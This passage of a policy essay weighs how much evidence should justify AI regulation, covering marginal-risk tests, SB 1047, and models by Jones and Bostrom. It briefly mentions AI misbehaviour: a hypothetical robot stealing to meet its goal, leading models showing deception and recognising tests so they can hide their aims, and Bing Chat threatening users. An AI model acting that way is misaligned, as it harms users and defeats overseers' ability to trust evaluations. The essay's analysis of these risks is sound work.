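The argument also treats permission as neutral. If the government allows the release of a model that a woman believes could kill her, she bears that risk because of other people's belief that the model is safe, which she can reasonably reject. Most people expect the state to protect them from dangers that others create, even if, as Narayanan and Kapoor could reply, the state coerces nobody by allowing a release. The principle is a good reason to ask more of those who want a restriction, but a much weaker reason to ask nothing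 of the developer.

### Policies that help even if the risk is negligible

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments adopt policies that are "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible". They developed the idea in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They use "normal" to mean that AI resembles electricity or the internet. They think AI may transform the economy, but over decades and under human control. They consider this the most typical outcome but don't claim to be certain.

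They doubt that evidence will settle the dispute between people who share this view and people who expect superintelligence. They also doubt that compromise will work, because a defence against one danger can make the other worse. Letting only a few firms build powerful AI may make a superintelligence easier to contain, but it will also give those firms a great deal of power. Open release spreads power more widely but could make a superintelligence uncontrollable.

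Narayanan and Kapoor therefore favour policies that remain helpful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them prove wrong. Most of these build resilience, meaning society's capacity to limit harm from any source. They sort them into four groups:

- protecting the foundations of democracy, such as a free press and equitable labour markets;
- building capacity through research funding, technical expertise in government and transparency requirements for developers;
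- direct preparation, such as early-warning systems, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and help for defenders who want to use AI;
- promoting competition and open release of models.

They call the first three groups "no regret" policies. They admit the fourth might make a superintelligent AI harder to control, but would pursue it cautiously and be ready to change course.

The journalist Derek Thompson has argued that AI's unpredictable abilities justify extraordinary government action. Narayanan and Kapoor answer him in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). They consider an intervention more extraordinary if it restricts activity because of anticipated harm, burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal democratic procedures. The more of these features it has, they argue, the stronger the justification it needs.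 They accept that precaution is sometimes warranted, but they expect restricting the best AI models to achieve little, because openly available models are only months behind. A delay of that length could still give defenders time to prepare.

They would rather put the effort into defences that work whether or not an attacker uses AI. Against biological weapons, they propose better screening of synthetic biology orders, tracking of dangerous materials, and trials in which trusted experts try to make dangerous compounds with AI. Against cyberattacks, they want AI-assisted security testing for schools, hospitals and power grids.

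All of this requires competent government, and Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the US federal government has a poor record. It has taken no concrete action even on transparency and auditing, which both camps support. A government that followed their advice on restrictions but neglected their advice on resilience would have neither restrictions nor resilience as a defence.

### The marginal-risk test

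Before deciding whether the evidence justifies a restriction, a regulator needs to know how much of the danger comes from the AI system. Marginal risk is the risk an AI system adds beyond what existing tools already make possible. A large team that included Narayanan and Kapoor proposed a six-step test of it in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), to assess the danger of publishing a model's weights. One of their examples is the use of AI to make sexual images of real people without their consent:

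1. *Name the threat and who would carry it out.* Individuals, or groups on platforms such as Reddit and Telegram, make images of public figures and people they know.
2. *Describe the existing risk.* People have long used Photoshop for this, and a Telegram bot using older techniques produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women.
3. *Describe the existing defences.* Social media platforms can remove the images, and a nonprofit called Stop NCII coordinates removals across platforms.
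4. *Look for evidence of added risk.* Users can adapt an open model to depict a particular person, after which people with no expertise can use it. They can also easily get round its safeguards. Several documented incidents have harmed real victims.
5. *Ask how hard the new risk is to defend against.* Many image models run on an iPhone, so stopping their spread is generally infeasible. Authorities can still act against models tailored for abuse and against people who distribute the images.
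6. *State the uncertainties and assumptions.* Even if future models have robust safeguards, people will go on misusing the old ones, and may move to encrypted or anonymous platforms.

The team concluded that open models add considerable risk here and that defence is hard. So the test can support government action, at least against harm that is already happening. Jotwell, which reviews legal scholarship, likewise notes that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes.

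The same test gave the opposite result for finding software flaws. Attackers already had automated tools for this, defenders could use them too, and the team knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully used open models to do it. They judged the added risk low, assuming that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that AI would not drastically change the balance between attack and defence. By 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor were less confident, writing that AI might upset that balance, as the first internet worms did, and that poorly defended institutions would be at real risk. A finding of low marginal risk can therefore go out of date within a couple of years.

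A finding of high marginal risk can arrive too late. By the time researchers had documented the sexual images, the models that made them were running on phones, and nobody could withdraw the models, which would have been the most direct remedy.

A regulator can also miss a large total risk by comparing each model only with the one before it. If each of ten releases makes a successful attack 5% more likely than it was with the previous one, attacks become 63% more likely overall, though no single release looks alarming. Measuring every model against the same fixed baseline would avoid this. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* acknowledges that the test also doesn't cover dangers nobody has thought of and has no step for weighing risks against benefits.

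### Two decisions from 2024

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, applied a similar test in July 2024, after President Biden asked for advice on powerful models with published weights. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* counted a risk or benefit only if it was greater for open models than for closed ones, greater than for other technologies, and additional to what already released models had brought.

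They found the evidence "not sufficient to definitively determine" either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. They recommended that the government monitor open models without restricting them for the time being. The government would collect evidence through research, audits and disclosures, compare the results with thresholds, and limit access if the danger grew.

Some of the findings behind this advice were specific to 2024. NTIA judged that no model then available gave more help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons than the internet did, and said its report offered relatively little insight into future models. It also warned that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might emerge only after developers had released the dangerous models. For earlier warning, it suggested watching the best closed models, because open ones were likely to match them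 within months or years. The inquiry's terms of reference excluded models with fewer than 10 billion weights, which left out some of the best-documented harm, because people were making non-consensual sexual images with much smaller models.

Two months later, Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to write and follow safety plans. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress from California had told him there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models cause mass casualties. Newsom wrote that California's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) quotes this passage and criticises such demands. Newsom also objected that the bill selected models by size and cost instead of by how people used them. The US Constitution lets legislatures regulate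 business on "rational speculation", so he was holding the bill to a stricter standard than the courts would have.

Newsom said that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before protecting the public, according to Transformer, a publication about AI, and a year later he signed a narrower law, SB 53. His position therefore required some evidence short of catastrophe, but when he demanded science, he didn't specify how much evidence would be enough.

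Narayanan and Kapoor treat the fight over SB 1047 as support for their principle. Some opponents were companies protecting their own interests, but in their experience many others thought the state was exceeding its authority, because its reasons convinced only people who already shared its premises. This opposition shows that the demand for justification has political force, but it doesn't show that the bill was illegitimate, since many legitimate laws have opponents who reject their premises.

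### What if the risk is high?

Readers who commented on the essay about extinction forecasts asked why a policy must be helpful if the risk is negligible but need not also be helpful if the risk is high. Suppose a policy costs *c* and brings benefits *b* that have nothing to do with catastrophe. It also removes a share *r* of the risk of a catastrophe that has probability *p* and would cause a loss *L*. The policy's net value is

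*b* − *c* + *p* × *r* × *L*.

Narayanan and Kapoor's rule in effect sets *p* to zero, so a policy passes only if *b* is greater than *c*. A policy that passes and doesn't increase the risk is also worth having at every higher value of *p*. The readers' extra condition therefore matters only when the policy makes a catastrophe more likely (*r* is negative). Narayanan and Kapoor say that open release might do that. They answer that governments should be ready to change course, but this is of limited use once developers have published the weights.

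The rule's larger drawback is that it rejects any policy whose only benefit is preventing catastrophe. Suppose a programme to screen orders for synthetic DNA costs $1 billion, prevents $2 billion of damage from ordinary outbreaks, and removes 1% of the extinction risk from AI. Suppose also that a licensing scheme for AI developers costs $10 billion, removes 20% of that risk, and has no other benefits. If extinction would cost Americans $3,300 trillion, as in the earlier calculations, the net values are as follows.

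| Chance of extinction | Screening | Licensing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | −$10 billion |
| 0.001% | $1.3 billion | −$3.4 billion |
| 0.01% | $4.3 billion | $56 billion |
| 1% | $331 billion | $6,590 billion |

Narayanan and Kapoor's rule would allow screening but not licensing, even though licensing is worth its cost once the risk exceeds about 0.0015%. Many people who call the risk negligible would not claim to know that it is below that level.

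*AI as Normal Technology* argues that restrictions could raise or lower risk, and by an uncertain amount, which implies that nobody knows the 20% either. If a few companies controlled all advanced AI, many products would share the same model and its flaws, much as Windows computers were vulnerable to the same worms in the 2000s. Fewer researchers would have the access they need to study safety. If *r* could be negative for licensing, the scheme might fail at every level of risk.

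That is a fair reason to doubt the table's last column. But in the essay about extinction forecasts, Narayanan and Kapoor go further and call restrictions on AI development "likely to increase x-risk" (existential risk). Commenters pointed out that this is hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody can estimate the risk. The Windows comparison makes the danger of shared flaws plausible, but it doesn't show that this danger is larger than the one a restriction would reduce. Narayanan and Kapoor don't need the stronger claim, because their argument about the burden of proof only requires that the effects of restrictions are unknown.

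### Harms that happen only once

Requiring demonstrated harm before restricting AI suits dangers that recur, such as fraud, but it poorly suits extinction, which could happen only once. Transformer points out that, ideally, an AI catastrophe will never happen, so we will never have evidence of one.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in part that research can often reveal whether a danger exists. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled the question. Narayanan and Kapoor call such a risk "speculative", meaning that it may be zero and that more research could tell us. They say the same of catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI system causes disaster by acting against its developer's or user's intentions. The comparison supports funding research, but it is less useful for deciding what to permit in the meantime,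 because astronomers knew which measurements they needed and had seven years to make them.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect small failures to give warning of large ones. A robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its owners would shut it down long before anyone trusted it with something important. Early failures would expose a clumsy system in this way, but a system that hid its aims could pass the early tests. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deceptive behaviour, and regard it as an engineering problem that AI can help to solve. But models have become better at recognising when they are being tested, so a good test result is weaker evidence than it once was.

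Narayanan and Kapoor's best reply is probably that the preparations they recommend don't depend on any forecast. Better-defended hospitals and screened DNA orders would help against an attack that nobody predicted. The reply is strong for terrorism and cyberattacks but much weaker for an uncontrolled superintelligence, which might overwhelm such defences. They consider the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent, but that is also a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject.

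Narayanan and Kapoor say that precaution needs a stronger justification, but they don't say how strong it must be. The justices in the Benzene case at least gave rough numbers for a significant and an insignificant risk. Without some standard, a sceptic can call each new piece of evidence insufficient. Transformer therefore challenges people who demand evidence to name in advance the findings that would make them act.

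### Whether benefits must meet the same standard

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt forecasts of abundance about as much as forecasts of doom. They expect AI's economic benefits to take decades. *AI as Normal Technology* cites a study in which 40% of American adults were using generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. They say nobody can reliably quantify the benefits lost when governments restrict AI, so their case depends little on future cures.

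The burden of proof still falls unequally, because a restriction has to wait until someone demonstrates its benefits, while a product can stay on the market without such evidence. This is reasonable for ordinary products, since people are free to buy things that don't work, but it is harder to defend for a product that endangers people who never chose to use it.

NTIA came closer to equal treatment. It applied its three conditions to benefits as well as risks and concluded that it couldn't tell which were larger. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* calls the size of the economic benefits "largely undocumented" and recommends that competition regulators measure them.

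Some advocates of the position apply it inconsistently even among harms. El Louadi (2025) urges governments in *Humanity in the Age of AI* to focus on observable harms instead of speculative ones, and counts job losses as observable because more than 300 million jobs are "at risk". But that figure counts jobs that somebody expects to disappear, so it is also an unverified projection.

If regulators applied the legitimacy principle evenly, it would also constrain developers. Suppose a company asks for an exemption from an existing safety law because its model will one day cure diseases. The people the law protects could reasonably reject that forecast, so the company should have to support it with evidence they can examine.

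## The case for counting the benefits that regulation would delay

Unlike Narayanan and Kapoor, some writers who are wary of restrictions base much of their argument on AI's future benefits. When a regulator restricts a technology, some products arrive late or never, and nobody can identify the people who would have gained from them. These writers want regulators to count from the start the loss or delay of projected benefits as a harm of regulation.

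How much people lose depends on whether a rule delays a benefit or prevents it. If a treatment would save 10,000 people a year, delaying it for three years leads to 30,000 deaths, while banning it leads to 10,000 deaths every year until someone finds a substitute. The regulator will hear from patients whom an approved treatment injures, but much less from the families of people who died waiting, because most of those families will never learn that the treatment could have existed.

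Golden rice is a common example of regulation delaying a benefit. It is genetically modified to produce beta-carotene, which prevents vitamin A deficiency. Broughel's *Rules for Robots* cites estimates that regulation delayed it by as much as ten years and that countless lives were lost as a result. But breeders also struggled to get good yields from the crop, so some of the delay would have happened anyway. Anyone who counts delayed benefits has to separate these causes, which is hard even in hindsight.

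### Broughel's test for AI rules

James Broughel, an economist at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, wants to judge all AI proposals by one procedure. He takes it from the Clinton order and the 2003 circular that already guide US agencies, and he would apply it to Congress too:

1. *Demonstrate that a problem exists*, with data that others can verify, and find its cause. If a facial recognition system misidentifies people of one race more often, the cause may be unrepresentative training data.
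2. *Define the desired outcome*, and choose the data that will show whether the rule is achieving it.
3. *List alternative solutions*, including doing nothing, repealing old rules and relying on existing law.
4. *Rank the alternatives* by their costs and benefits, by the cost of achieving an agreed goal, or by the risks each one removes and creates.

The regulator accounts for delayed benefits by comparing every other option with doing nothing, meaning what AI would have brought without a new rule. For self-driving cars, Broughel lists nine options, ranging from no action to a national incident database to compulsory testing before release. He is especially wary of licences, which he expects to shut out small firms and open-source developers.

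He makes an exception for extinction. He thinks cost-benefit analysis is open to Pascal's mugging there, because a small chance of saving humanity can seem to justify almost any sacrifice. He would instead ask for empirical proof that the danger exists and that the proposed remedy works.

For such dangers, he borrows a framework that Fred Smith, the institute's founder, published in 1997 during the debate over the Kyoto climate treaty. The regulator first asks whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people across a wide range of tasks, is feasible. She then asks whether it would be an existential danger, a moderate one or harmless, and whether any policy could prevent the harm at a reasonable cost. Finally, she chooses between prevention, such as bans and licences, and resilience, which relies on markets and growing wealth to help society cope with whatever happens.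 Broughel finds that resilience is better in four of eight scenarios and that either strategy might be better in the other four, so he concludes that resilience should be the default.

The number of scenarios that favor resilience carries little weight, because it follows from how Broughel defined them. Resilience wins where AGI is impossible, where it is harmless, and in two cases where no preventive policy would work. He leaves the choice open when a cheap policy could prevent extinction, the case that supporters of prevention care about most. The Kyoto comparison has a similar weakness. Broughel points out that the United States never joined the treaty but roughly met its target, but he also concedes that most scientists now accept that the planet is warming, so the people who doubted the danger in the 1990s were wrong.

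Broughel accepts strict precaution when a harm is fairly likely, devastating and irreversible. He thinks the law could reasonably restrict software that would probably give people easy access to methods for making dangerous pathogens.

### Howell's argument for case-by-case rules

Bronwyn Howell, who studies regulation at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), objects to general precaution for a different reason. In AEI's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), she argues that regulators' risk-management methods, designed for older AI systems, suit large language models badly. She favors rules for specific applications instead.

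In an interview, Pethokoukis and Howell's *Regulating AI* (2024), Howell argues that precaution suits medicines better than AI. It works tolerably well for medicines because the maker controls the product, researchers can test doses, and everyone knows that patients are the people at risk. A language model may contain software from many sources, and other firms may build products on it that its developer did not foresee. A regulator who sets limits in advance is therefore likely to guard against harmless uses and stop valuable ones. Howell compares this with the early rule that a man carrying a flag must walk in front of a car. The rule addressed the danger of runaway horses, although an engine was easier to control than a horse, and pedestrians learned to watch the flag instead of the car.

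Howell prefers to rely largely on laws that deal with harm after it happens. She notes that Stanford researchers counted only 123 harmful AI incidents in 2023, a tiny number compared with how often people used the technology. The count includes only reported incidents, and it can't show what more capable models will do. Her argument is strongest for harms that courts can compensate, such as a faulty medical diagnosis, but a court can do little about a harm that kills millions of people or bankrupts the company responsible.

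### How regulatory costs might cost lives

Some economists measure the harm of regulation in deaths. People with higher incomes buy more medical care, so a rule that makes people poorer should cause some of them to die earlier. *Death by Regulation* (Broughel and Viscusi, 2017) estimates that a rule lowers life expectancy overall once it costs about $99 million for each life it saves, with a range of $75.4 million to $123.2 million. A later paper, *The Mortality Cost of Expenditures*, puts the midpoint at $108.5 million for 2019.

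The formula comes from Viscusi (1994), in *Mortality Effects of Regulatory Costs and Policy Evaluation Criteria*:

cost per death caused = value of a statistical life ÷ share of each extra dollar that people spend on health.

Suppose $10 million of health spending saves one life, as we would expect if people buy health care until more is no longer worth the price. Suppose also that people spend ten cents of each extra dollar on health. A rule that costs them $100 million would then reduce their health spending by $10 million and lead to one more death.

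Broughel and Viscusi use a formula because the direct evidence is hard to interpret. Illness lowers people's incomes, so a simple comparison of rich and poor exaggerates how much poverty harms health. Studies that relied on such comparisons put the cost per death at only $8 million to $26 million. Natural experiments have produced conflicting results on whether income affects mortality. One study of Swedish lottery players found that winning lowered the chance of dying, while another found no effect on adult mortality. Americans whose birth dates entitled them to larger Social Security payments died at higher rates. Broughel and Viscusi reply that most studies finding no effect covered only a few years or only adults. Income probably does affect mortality in the long run, but the $99 million figure depends on the theory that people spend sensibly on their health.

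The test is also easier to pass than ordinary cost-benefit analysis. A rule that costs $50 million per life saved passes it, even though regulators value a life at only about $10 million. The test matters most where the law forbids an agency to weigh costs against benefits, because the agency can still ask whether a rule prevents more deaths than it causes.

The formula sets a very low bar for rules that reduce catastrophic risks. If an AI rule cost the United States 1% of GDP for one year, or about $310 billion, the formula implies roughly 3,100 deaths. The rule would pass if it lowered the chance that all 330 million Americans die by one in 100,000, because that would save 3,300 lives on average. Converting the $310 billion into deaths also doesn't make that figure any better supported. An accountant can check what firms spend on compliance, but the income that AI would have generated is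 an unverified projection.

### Jones's model of growth and extinction

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, weighs the growth lost by stopping AI against the danger of continuing. In his simplest model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year, but each year of using it carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. He values a year of an American's life at about $250,000, roughly six times what the average person consumes in a year. Another year of AI therefore brings a gain of 10% of consumption and an expected loss of 1% × 6 = 6%, so society should continue. As people get richer, the value of a year of life rises relative to consumption. Society should stop when a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption, because the expected loss then equals the 10% gain.

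When that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With logarithmic utility, a dollar is worth half as much to someone who is twice as rich. The value of a year of life then climbs from six to ten times consumption only after consumption has grown *e*⁴, or about 55-fold, which takes 40 years. The chance of surviving those years is

*e*^(−0.01 × 40) = 67%,

so society accepts about a one-in-three chance of extinction.

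Economists measure risk aversion with a coefficient, which is 1 for logarithmic utility and higher for stronger aversion. At 2, an extra dollar is worth a quarter as much to someone twice as rich. Society then stops after 4.5 years, with consumption up by 57% and a total risk of 4%. At 3, it stops after 2.4 years, with a total risk of 2%.

All these answers fall to zero if the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%. The first year would then bring an expected loss worth 2% × 6 = 12% of consumption and a gain of only 10%, so society should never start. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up". With logarithmic utility, a difference in risk that nobody can measure can therefore change the model's optimal choice from accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction to accepting none.

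His second model drops the yearly risk and calculates the largest one-off chance of extinction worth accepting. The table gives his results and adds a column that applies his equation to a ten-year rise in life expectancy.

| Coefficient of risk aversion | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and ten more years of life | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 39% | 57% |
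| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 9.3% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 6.4% | 26.5% |

Infinite wealth justifies so little risk in the lower rows because consumption can improve a life only up to a limit. With a coefficient of 2, an average American's life today scores 6 on a scale with an upper limit of 7. To move from 6 to 7 at once, she should accept at most a one-in-seven chance of death, or 14%. Ordinary growth of 2% a year would provide roughly half of that improvement anyway, which lowers the maximum acceptable risk to 7%.

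Longer life has no such ceiling. Jones assumes that AI might cut the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. Because he discounts the future by 1% a year, the value of a person's remaining life rises from the equivalent of 50 years to about 67. A 25% chance of losing everything cancels that gain, since 0.75 × 67 is about 50. Faster growth accounts for the few remaining percentage points of the break-even risk.

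In later slides, Jones summarises the highest justifiable risk without longer lives as "2% or less" for coefficients of 2 and 3, but his table supports this only for 3. With the coefficient of 1.4 that OMB adopted in 2023, his equation gives about 12%. The assumed gain in lifespan matters at least as much as the choice of coefficient. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts associate rapid progress with ten more years of life, not a hundred, which would justify a risk of 6% to 9% at the higher coefficients. The 25% result therefore depends on a far more optimistic medical forecast than theirs.

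Jones leaves out the possibility that waiting would make AI safer. He also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, though many people think extinction is worse. Giving more weight to the future doesn't always favour caution in his model. With a coefficient of 3 and infinite consumption, the extra weight lowers the acceptable risk from 2.6% to 0.9% if lives stay the same length, but raises it from 27% to 91% if AI halves the death rate, because future generations would live longer too.

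### Bostrom on when to launch

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence with risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths by curing disease and ageing. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If everyone had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching superintelligence with a probability *x* of killing everyone raises average remaining life if

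(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any *x* below 97%. If people gained only 20 years, the same formula would give a limit of 33%.

These limits compare launching now with never launching. When Bostrom allows for safety research that lowers the risk over time, he often finds a delay worthwhile, typically of less than ten years. The delay should be short if research makes AI safer very quickly, because little waiting is needed, or if research achieves almost nothing, because waiting brings little benefit. In many cases he would move quickly towards AGI and then pause briefly before full deployment.

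Bostrom counts only people who are already alive. In a note introducing an online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he warns that other important factors would affect the best timing overall. Someone who also cares about future generations could accept a much longer delay, since those generations would lose everything to extinction but little to a delay of a few decades. The 97% figure also depends on a thirty-five-fold increase in remaining life, which has no precedent in medicine.

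### The argument in US policy

The Trump administration has made lost benefits a central argument against AI rules. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, promises "an industrial revolution, an information revolution, and a renaissance" all at once. It lists new drugs, materials and ways of producing energy, without estimating how likely or large these gains are. Researchers have already achieved one of its examples, using AI to read ancient scrolls. The plan also asks federal standards officials to help measure how much AI raises productivity in fields such as health care, which could provide some of the missing evidence. The plan is a policy statement and doesn't itself override any state law.

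Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 went further. It created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some broadband funds, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The order cites trillions of dollars of investment as evidence of benefit and credits the administration's earlier deregulation for it. The investment shows how much investors expect from AI, but their expectations may be wrong. By May 2026 the Commerce Department's review of state laws had stalled, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker law that month, before any court had ruled on challenges from xAI and the Justice Department.

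In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state laws that it considers too burdensome. Under its framework, states could still enforce general laws against fraud and protect children, but they "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, defended the framework by saying that 50 different sets of state rules "threaten to stifle innovation", but he gave no figure for the future benefits that would be lost.

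Nobody has established how large that loss would be. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology industry association, told a panel on December 1, 2026 that inconsistent rules could be especially costly for small businesses and drive some services out of certain states (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). A year earlier, Alan Butler, who runs a privacy group, claimed that there was no evidence that AI companies couldn't comply with existing state laws (Butler, 2025, *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*). He also pointed out that these companies have put hundreds of millions of dollars into political campaigning. Large companies can probably afford to comply, but it is less clear whether start-ups can. Regulators could settle part of this dispute by collecting data on what firms spend on compliance and which services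 they withdraw.

As of December 2026, Congress has not overridden the state laws. In 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year moratorium on enforcing them. The Federal Trade Commission has proposed a policy statement under which federal law would displace some state AI rules, but critics say the agency lacks the power to do this. The leading bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from adding their own risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting duties for developers. One of its two sponsors now wants to let stricter state laws stand. Democrats won both chambers in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), so the administration's approach will probably face more resistance from January.

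The White House has also accepted some precautions. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on "super intelligence", which the Associated Press described as an agreement to "self-police". It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. None of its reported terms depends on a forecast of benefits.

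### Whether unverified harms count too

Supporters of this position often accept unverified benefits while rejecting unverified harms. Broughel asks for verifiable data before anyone regulates, but he calls AI's benefits "immense" and predicts that hasty rules would probably make the United States fall behind. He gives no comparable data for either claim. Howell says nobody knows what AI models can do, yet she expects them to benefit "the whole of humanity". If that ignorance makes it impossible to forecast the harms, it should also weaken confidence in the benefits.

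The administration has been less consistent than its rhetoric suggests. National Law Review describes its March framework as focused on "demonstrable harms". But in May, after previews of Anthropic's Mythos model raised fears about cyberattacks, officials considered requiring government clearance before companies could release some advanced models. They were evidently willing to consider a future harm when it seemed close enough.

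Broughel can defend treating projected benefits and harms unequally by appealing to a presumption of liberty, much as Narayanan and Kapoor do. That presumption may justify putting the burden of proof on the regulator, but it doesn't make a forecast of cures any more reliable. Someone who relies on the presumption can't also claim to have shown that the benefits of freedom outweigh the dangers.

Jones and Bostrom treat both sides more evenly, because they give the catastrophe a probability and compare it with the gains. They essentially calculate expected value and count delayed benefits as a loss. This doesn't automatically favour lighter rules, since Jones would stop AI immediately if the yearly risk were 2%.

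### What past technologies can show

A better reply for defenders of the position is that past technologies provide a base rate for benefits (a record of how often similar things turned out well), while no technology has ever caused human extinction. The record of benefits is impressive. Jones notes that US output per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years and is roughly 18 times what it was in 1870.

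That record supports ordinary benefits much better than extraordinary ones. Electricity, cars, computers and the internet all arrived during those 150 years, and long-run growth stayed near 2%. By that base rate, AI should help to sustain growth of 2%, not raise it to 10% or 30%. Suppose AI supplied a quarter of that growth, or half a percentage point a year. A rule that delayed AI throughout the economy by one year would then lower output by about 0.5%, or about $155 billion a year, until the economy caught up. That cost is substantial, though most rules would delay only part of AI, and it is far smaller than forecasts of explosive growth imply.

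The absence of past extinctions is weaker evidence than the record of growth, because we can infer little from it about a technology that might act on its own. Past technologies have caused smaller disasters as well as benefits. Leaded petrol, asbestos and chlorofluorocarbons were all useful, but did serious damage before governments restricted them. Growth continued after those restrictions, though nobody knows how much faster it would have been without them.

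## The case for rules that produce evidence and tighten when it arrives

Supporters of the four positions described so far mostly disagree about what regulators should do with the evidence they already have. A fifth group would use regulation to get more evidence. They would start with light rules that require developers to investigate and disclose, and add stricter duties if the findings are alarming.

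*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, by the computer scientists Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, argues that a poor understanding of AI's risks is a reason to pass rules now that produce evidence about them.

### Why the available evidence is skewed

Casper and colleagues think a regulator who relies on existing evidence will overlook some dangers, partly because companies choose what evidence to release. In February 2023 Microsoft launched Bing Chat, a search assistant that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft patched the faults but never published a report on what caused them, so outside researchers learned little from the episode.

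Researchers also favour what they can measure. They can easily check whether a language model makes hostile remarks about an ethnic group, and developers can train it to stop, but subtler biases often remain after the training. Standard tests can measure the wrong thing. A review of tests meant to show whether AI systems are harmless found that many mainly reflected how capable the systems were.

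A system with a good record can still be dangerous. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine flights before it broke apart in 1986, and those successes helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings. But nine successes are weak evidence of safety, because even if each launch had a one-in-ten chance of disaster, there would be a 39% chance (0.9^9) of nine successes in a row.

People who study AI often have close ties to the industry. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were each among the 20 organisations with the most papers at a leading AI conference in 2023. An analysis of 100 influential papers from 2008 to 2019 found that they emphasised technical performance far more than users' rights or ethics. Casper and colleagues suspect that the field therefore produces more evidence of AI's benefits than of its harms.

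The evidence on benefits may also be thin, because a paper showing that a model scores higher on a test doesn't show that anyone's life has improved. Safety researchers also look for dangerous behaviour and publish it when they find it, which skews the record toward harms. Regulators have good reason to distrust the existing evidence, but they can't assume that the missing evidence would be alarming.

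### Fifteen ways to get more evidence

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. Banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. They accept that limited scientific understanding can justify postponing a substantive rule, but they think it makes a process rule more urgent, because the rule would supply some of the missing knowledge.

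All 15 of their proposed goals are process rules. The first is a government institute that studies risks and evaluates AI systems. Nine more concern what developers must document:

- their most advanced models, which they would register even if they only use them internally, along with each model's intended uses and scale;
- the risks, as assessed both by the developer and by an independent third party, and the plans for reducing them;
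- how people use the models after release, and with what effects;
- security measures, computing resources and procedures for shutting a model down.

Two goals are meant to ensure that somebody acts on the documents. Developers would publish redacted versions and give regulators the full ones, and courts could compare a defendant's documents with those of its competitors. The last three goals are labels on AI-generated content, protection for whistleblowers and prompt reports of serious incidents.

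Letting courts compare developers' risk documents addresses a perverse incentive. Lawyers commonly warn companies against writing down the dangers of their products, because a plaintiff could later use the documents. A company that never investigates a danger can therefore be in a better legal position than one that does. If every developer had to document its risks, none could protect itself by keeping no records, and a developer that took fewer precautions than its rivals would be more likely to lose a lawsuit. The comparison works only if at least one rival takes good precautions, because otherwise each developer can defend itself by showing that the others did no more.

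In February 2025, none of the seven jurisdictions that Casper and colleagues compared gave courts this power. The European Union had fully adopted nine of the other goals, but the United States had adopted only one, a government institute.

They call the downside of requiring registration above a computing threshold practically negligible, since at worst some companies do unnecessary paperwork. That seems right for registration but less convincing for an independent risk assessment, because a developer that must wait for the assessor before releasing a model loses time, as it would under a temporary ban. The 15 goals also include no duty to show that promised benefits are real, although reports on how people use a model could provide some evidence of them.

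### What "evidence-based" policy requires

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* criticizes *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers, including Narayanan. They wanted risks to meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopted "highly committal" policies. Casper and colleagues think the article's four milestones, such as a classification of risks and a blueprint for responding to them, are too vague for anyone to tell when they have been reached. They fear that companies could use similar arguments to delay regulation, as tobacco and fossil-fuel companies did. They also object that five of the 17 researchers had business affiliations that the article didn't disclose.

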